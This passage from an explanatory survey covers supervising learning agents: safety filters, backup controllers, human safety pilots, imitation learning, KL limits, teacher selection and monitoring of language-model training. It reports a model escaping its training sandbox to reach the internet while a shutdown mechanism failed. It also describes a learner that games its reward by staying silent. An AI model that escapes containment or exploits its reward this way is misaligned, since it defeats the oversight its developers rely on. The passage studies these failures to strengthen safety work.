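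The filter in their experiments was close to the test for recoverable states. Before each action, it simulated the action followed by a backup manoeuvre and permitted the action if the car would stop safely. The backup used no information about the tasks, which were to reach a goal among pillars and to drive quickly around a circle. Over five training runs on each task, the car never hit a pillar or crossed a wall, and the filtered learner ended up with at least as much reward as learners without the filter. It also learned faster on the circle task because it spent less time on dangerous attempts.

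A real backup may not produce a perfect filter. If the backup can stop but not swerve, the filter will block some actions that a more skilful backup could make safe. The learner may then miss the best policy, though it can still do much better than the backup at the task. The proof also requires the same filter to stay on after training.

### When the mentor leaves

A learner that does well under supervision may do badly without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 learners, many with a backup controller that stepped in whenever the learner was about to break a safety rule, and then tested each learner with and without the backup.

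In the most informative task, a small spacecraft had to dock with another one without going too fast. These are the success rates with one type of backup, each averaged over ten learners:

| Version of the task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the backup | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
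| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learners sometimes come to depend on the backup. Whether this happens is partly luck, since learners with the same training but different random seeds turned out differently. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it. On the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, removing the backup made almost no difference to learners trained with or without the penalty.

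A learner can also depend on its backup for safety even when it succeeds about as often without it. Learners trained in two dimensions with another type of backup and no penalty docked successfully 85% of the time with the backup and 83% without it. But without the backup, they broke a safety rule on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, while learners trained with a penalty did so on only about one step in 565.

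Oh and colleagues' setup helps explain this. If a filter replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the learner gets the same reward as if it had chosen the safe action itself, so it has no reason to stop proposing the dangerous one. This is harmless while the filter is on but may be disastrous once the filter is removed.

A penalty for takeovers gives the learner a reason to avoid them. TS2C also has one, which the researchers found important for performance. But a badly designed penalty can do harm. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the car learned not to drive when each takeover carried a fixed penalty.

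More recent evidence is consistent with keeping the backup. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the backup and its penalty made the controllers worse on all three tasks. On a pendulum, for example, the controller had to act more often, with the average interval between actions falling from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds. The experiment removed the backup and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

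It is possible to estimate the danger before the mentor leaves. Until the first rescue, a learner with a mentor and a learner without one behave identically. A learner on its own can therefore fail only in an episode where the mentor would have had to rescue it, or where it would have failed despite the mentor. Turchetta and colleagues use this to prove that a learner will be safe enough alone if

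(expected rescues per episode) + (expected failures per episode with the mentor) ≤ acceptable failures per episode

For example, if the mentor has to rescue the learner in one episode out of 200, and the learner fails in another one out of 1,000, the learner's risk of failing without the mentor is at most 0.6% per episode. If there are no rescues or failures in n independent episodes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on this risk.

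The learner has to stop learning before this test begins, because a learner that is still changing can find new ways to fail, as one did in Road Runner. The test episodes must also resemble those the learner will face without the mentor. If the learner still needs regular rescues, the mentor can't leave, even if the learner has become much better at the task than the mentor.

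## How can humans and existing agents share the supervision?

People and programs tend to fail in different ways as mentors, so a team may do better with both. It can assign each mentor the dangers it handles best, train a program to imitate a person, or let the learner choose which mentor to ask.

### Automatic limits and a safety pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reports that four teams flew AI agents on it, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. The agents had learned to fly in simulators and went on to practise dogfights against another F-16.

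They were skilful before they were safe. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents beat human pilots five times out of five in simulated dogfights, at a time when nobody had yet trained them to follow safety guidelines. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, explains that machine learning had long been off limits because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. On the X-62A, two further layers provided that control:

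- The learned agent chose the manoeuvres. Nobody had to trust it to be safe in every situation.
- An automatic "safety trip" system could disengage the agent if the aircraft went beyond limits that engineers had set in advance.
- The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently and fly the aircraft themselves. They were there for whatever the limits left out.

This arrangement also sped up development. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trip system with letting a team update its agents with flight data and fly the new versions within hours. The protective layers could stay the same while the agents changed.

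The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall joined a flight in May 2024, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. These results are encouraging about the agents, but they are weak evidence about the protective layers, which were almost never used. Even 20 flights without an intervention would be compatible with a 14% chance of needing one on the next flight. The agents also did their trial and error in simulators, so the X-62A is an example of supervising a policy that has already learned a lot, rather than one that is still exploring.

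Layers of supervision can also weaken each other. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software delayed hard braking partly to give the operator time to react, while the operator was looking at her phone. Each layer should therefore work as if the other might fail.

### An agent that learns to act like the human

A person can also hand over routine decisions to a program that has learned to make them as she would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that acts when it is confident about what its mentor would do and asks her otherwise. Earlier theory assumed that training could start over after a mistake, but this imitator must learn without starting over.

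Like Mentee, the imitator has a list of policies that the mentor might be following, and updates their probabilities whenever she acts. At each step it ranks the policies by probability. It takes a policy seriously if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. Then

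P(the imitator takes action a by itself) = min π(a | h), over the policies π that it takes seriously

where h is the history. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

Suppose a robot is at a junction and considers three policies possible:

| Possible mentor policy | Current probability | Chance of turning left | Chance of turning right |
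|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 100% |

With an α of 0.1, the robot ignores policy C, because 5% is less than a tenth of the total. It turns left without asking with probability 50%, turns right without asking with probability 20%, and asks with probability 30%. With an α of 0.01, it takes C into account, so it never turns left without asking, and it asks 80% of the time.

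The chance that the imitator ever drops the true policy from the set it considers is at most α divided by that policy's prior probability. If the prior probability is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, this chance is at most 1%. As long as the true policy stays in the set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action can't be higher than the mentor's own, so the imitator never does anything by itself that she would never do. Even counting the steps on which it asks, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if she were choosing.

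Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Clients like variety, so she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. This gives about 530,000 possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the correct set. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit.

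The imitator also asks less and less often in general. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is finite. This rules out a probability that shrinks as slowly as 1/t^(1/3), but not one that shrinks as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 questions in a million steps and 63,000 in a billion. So the mentor may never be able to leave for good. The bound on the total is more than 10^44 in the restaurant example, which is too large to help plan her time.

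They also prove that events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. This result matters most for safety, but it is useful mainly for things the mentor would practically never do and is very weak for ordinary risks. Even in the most favourable case, with two possible actions and 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events that have less than about a one in 10^39 chance under the mentor.

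It also assumes that the mentor acts the same way regardless of who has been making the decisions. A person who relaxes because the imitator has been doing well breaks this assumption. The mentor's policy must also be on the imitator's list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings.

An imitator that meets these conditions could serve as the safe existing agent for another learner and would need far less of the human's time. It would be about as good at the task as the human and would repeat her mistakes.

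### Staying close to the imitator is not staying close to the person

A designer can use an imitator in two ways. The imitator can choose actions for the learner, as Mentee's mentor does, or the learner can choose its own actions as long as it stays close to what the imitator would do. Developers of language models commonly use the second method. They train the model to earn more reward while limiting how far it moves from a base model trained to predict human text.

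The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which Mentee uses to measure how far its beliefs have moved. For a single choice, it is

KL(learner ‖ imitator) = Σ_a π(a) · ln [ π(a) / ρ(a) ]

where π(a) is the learner's probability of taking action a and ρ(a) is the imitator's. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn that a learner can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the person being imitated. Suppose a plant operator would never open a certain valve. An imitator trained on only part of her work has too little data to rule the action out, so it gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A learner that always opens the valve is then only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but infinitely far from the operator, because her probability of opening it is zero.

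An imitator acting by itself would open the valve only once in 1,000 times, but a reward-seeking learner may find that opening it brings high reward and do it every time. The imitator's small uncertainties are therefore much more dangerous when a learner can exploit them.

The problem is worst in new situations. Suppose that in one description of the operator she always behaves normally, while in another she behaves normally until the first snowfall and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second takes 30 more bits to write as a program, an imitator that favours short programs makes it about a billion times less probable than the first. Evidence from before the snowfall cannot reduce its probability further, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour until then. When the snow comes, the learner can switch to maximising reward and incur a total penalty of at most about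 21 nats, however long it continues.

More training data helps surprisingly little, because an event stops being unprecedented only once it has happened. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They mention that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

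They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the original model wrote the student's replies, and the reward was an automatic rating of how positive each reply was. The learner could move at most 10 or 20 nats from the original model over the whole conversation.

When the learner had an allowance of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty lines are short, the conversation could fit many more of them. The learner used most of its allowance at the start, and once the silence had begun, the original model also predicted more of it. With 10 nats, the learner stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, another language model, preferred the original teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat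 version.

A limit of 10 nats lets the learner always do something that the original model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that the teacher kept silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations, so the learner was probably further from the people than from the model that imitated them. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, though. The theoretical argument also depends on dangerous plans that earn a lot of reward being simple enough to exploit in the same way, which the experiment didn't test.

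Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the learner's distance from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as this imitator counts the person's true policy as plausible, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A learner within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. However, the learner must sometimes stop and ask, and it may never find strategies far beyond anything a person would try. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Using several models and acting only where they agree might come close, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes could happen, because the models may all leave out the same possibility.

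### Choosing whom to ask

When several mentors are available, asking the best one every time may be a waste. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study a learner that can't see its own reward. At each step it either takes an action and sees the outcome, or pays a teacher to say which of two outcomes is better. The teachers differ in price and reliability. A teacher with reliability β prefers outcome i to outcome j with probability

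1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_i − U_j)))

where U_i and U_j are the true values of the outcomes. A teacher with a β of zero guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right.

The learner keeps a probability for every possible set of values and simulates many possible futures to decide what to do next. It asks a question when the answer is likely to improve its later choices by more than the penalty for asking.

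A less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. A perfect teacher always prefers the better outcome, so the learner can't tell from its answers how much better that outcome is. If β is 0.5, a teacher picks the better outcome 62% of the time when the values differ by 1 and 82% of the time when they differ by 3. After enough answers, the learner can estimate the difference, which it may need when choosing between risky actions.

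In the main experiment, the learner recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. Across 20 versions of the problem with 25 runs each, it earned more reward than learners that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. A version that couldn't choose which professor to ask did much worse and usually failed to find the best conference.

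However, the comparison with the fixed methods exaggerates the new method's advantage, because those methods had to rely on a professor with a β of 0.01, who would be right only about 52% of the time even if the values differed by 7. The comparison with random professors is better evidence that choosing the professor matters.

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, with medical tests as the teachers. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate. The learner found the best vaccine with few tests. A learner that picked vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial, but it didn't identify the best vaccine.

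The designer doesn't have to know each teacher's reliability beforehand. If two teachers compare the same pair of outcomes many times, and one picks the worse outcome 20% of the time and the other 5%, their reliabilities are in the ratio ln 4 to ln 19, so the second is about twice as reliable. An earlier method, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), requires these error rates in advance.

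Later methods also consider what the question is about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, describes one that jointly chooses conversations and the people to judge them. The review notes that many earlier methods assume a person is equally expert in every context. That is clearly false, since a surgeon may not be an expert driver. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assigns each example to one person based on their reliability and how much work they can take on. This saves experts' time but provides no second opinion on each example.

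*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Choosing which cases to send to the expensive rater works better than sending them at random if the cheap rater is much less accurate on some recognisable kinds of case than on others. If the cheap rater's errors are equally large on all kinds of case, choosing at random works just as well. A team that wants a program to handle routine cases and a person to handle difficult ones therefore has to know which cases are difficult for the program.

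In all these methods, the teachers give opinions but never take control. A wrong answer about a conference reduces the reward slightly, and the learner can ask again. Choosing a mentor who will take control requires a stricter rule. The learner should first exclude every mentor who couldn't safely take over in the present state, and only then compare cost and usefulness. A program may be the only mentor fast enough to take over a van approaching an obstacle at 80 km/h, but a van that has stopped in front of a fallen tree can wait for a person.

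### Supervising language models that learn by acting

Language models now learn by acting too. A model attempts tasks with tools, for example by writing and running code, and receives a reward for the result. Developers run this training in a sandbox, a computer environment that limits what the model can access.

In 2026, OpenAI described how it divides the supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains the system:

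1. Small programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. If something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. Likely violations of critical security limits go to human teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

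People couldn't read everything themselves. If 1,000 copies of a model each produced 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. A company would need nearly 30,000 people to read them all, assuming each person could read 150,000 tokens in a working day. The programs that investigate the classifiers' alarms are also necessary. If the classifiers raised a false alarm on one token in a million, people without these investigators would have to look into 4,300 false alarms every day. Investigators that correctly dismissed 99% of them would leave 43. But people would never see a real violation that the investigators dismissed.

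OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This extra computing is easier to supply than human attention, and will likely remain so as the number of agents grows.

The sandbox remains essential because humans respond slowly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the decision can take another 30, so an agent could act for an hour before anyone stops it. But sandboxes can fail too. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this incident to the pause in training that followed and reports that a shutdown mechanism also failed.

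OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each training task to shut itself down. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers.

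Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

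OpenAI's guidelines give people and programs different work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, AI agents should clean the training data, and people should review it too. Monitors should watch the model's actions live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the same guidelines, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should have a veto. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, the run should stop automatically. This last rule is good because it doesn't rely on someone responding to the alarm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model.

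These monitors assess what the model does and can have it stopped. A mentor in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's sense instead chooses the next action, so that the learner can see what happens and learn from it. Monitoring is enough when stopping is safe, as it usually is in a sandbox. But if an agent is stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, someone has to finish the job or undo it safely, and a program that is good at detecting violations may not be able to do either.

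Monitoring may also get harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI has found this with its own models. OpenAI therefore proposes that developers show they can still monitor a model before it passes an agreed level of capability.

### When people and programs make the same mistakes

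Two layers of supervision are much safer than one only if they tend to miss different dangers. Suppose a program misses one danger in 20, and so does the person who checks it. If their errors are independent, one danger in 400 gets past both. But if the person misses 40% of the dangers that the program misses, one in 50 gets past both, eight times as many.

A program and the person who checks it are likely to miss the same dangers if the program learned from her. If she doesn't know that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, she won't teach an imitator to avoid it, and she won't object when the imitator mixes them. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that the action is safe. A lapse is easier to correct than a gap in knowledge. Saunders and colleagues found wrong labels in their Blocker's training data by rechecking it, but rechecking wouldn't have revealed a danger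 they didn't know about.

Adding more mentors doesn't by itself correct mistakes they share. If three mentors are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they are all wrong about the same cases. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share the same values and differ only in how often they make random errors. A learner that relies on this assumption will become increasingly confident in a mistake that all its teachers share.

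Language models can also pass faults to one another when a developer uses one model to write training data for another or to grade its work. The guidelines reported by IT之家 recommend that developers be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its effects. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor and a learner with similar training may have similar blind spots, and the people reading the alarms will see only what the monitor has detected.

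Supervisors that get their information from different sources are less likely to fail together. The F-16's ground collision system works from a stored map, so it still protects a pilot who has lost consciousness. Outsiders can test how independent two supervisors are by planting dangers that neither the human nor the program's trainers chose and counting how many both miss. Testing each supervisor separately can't provide this number.
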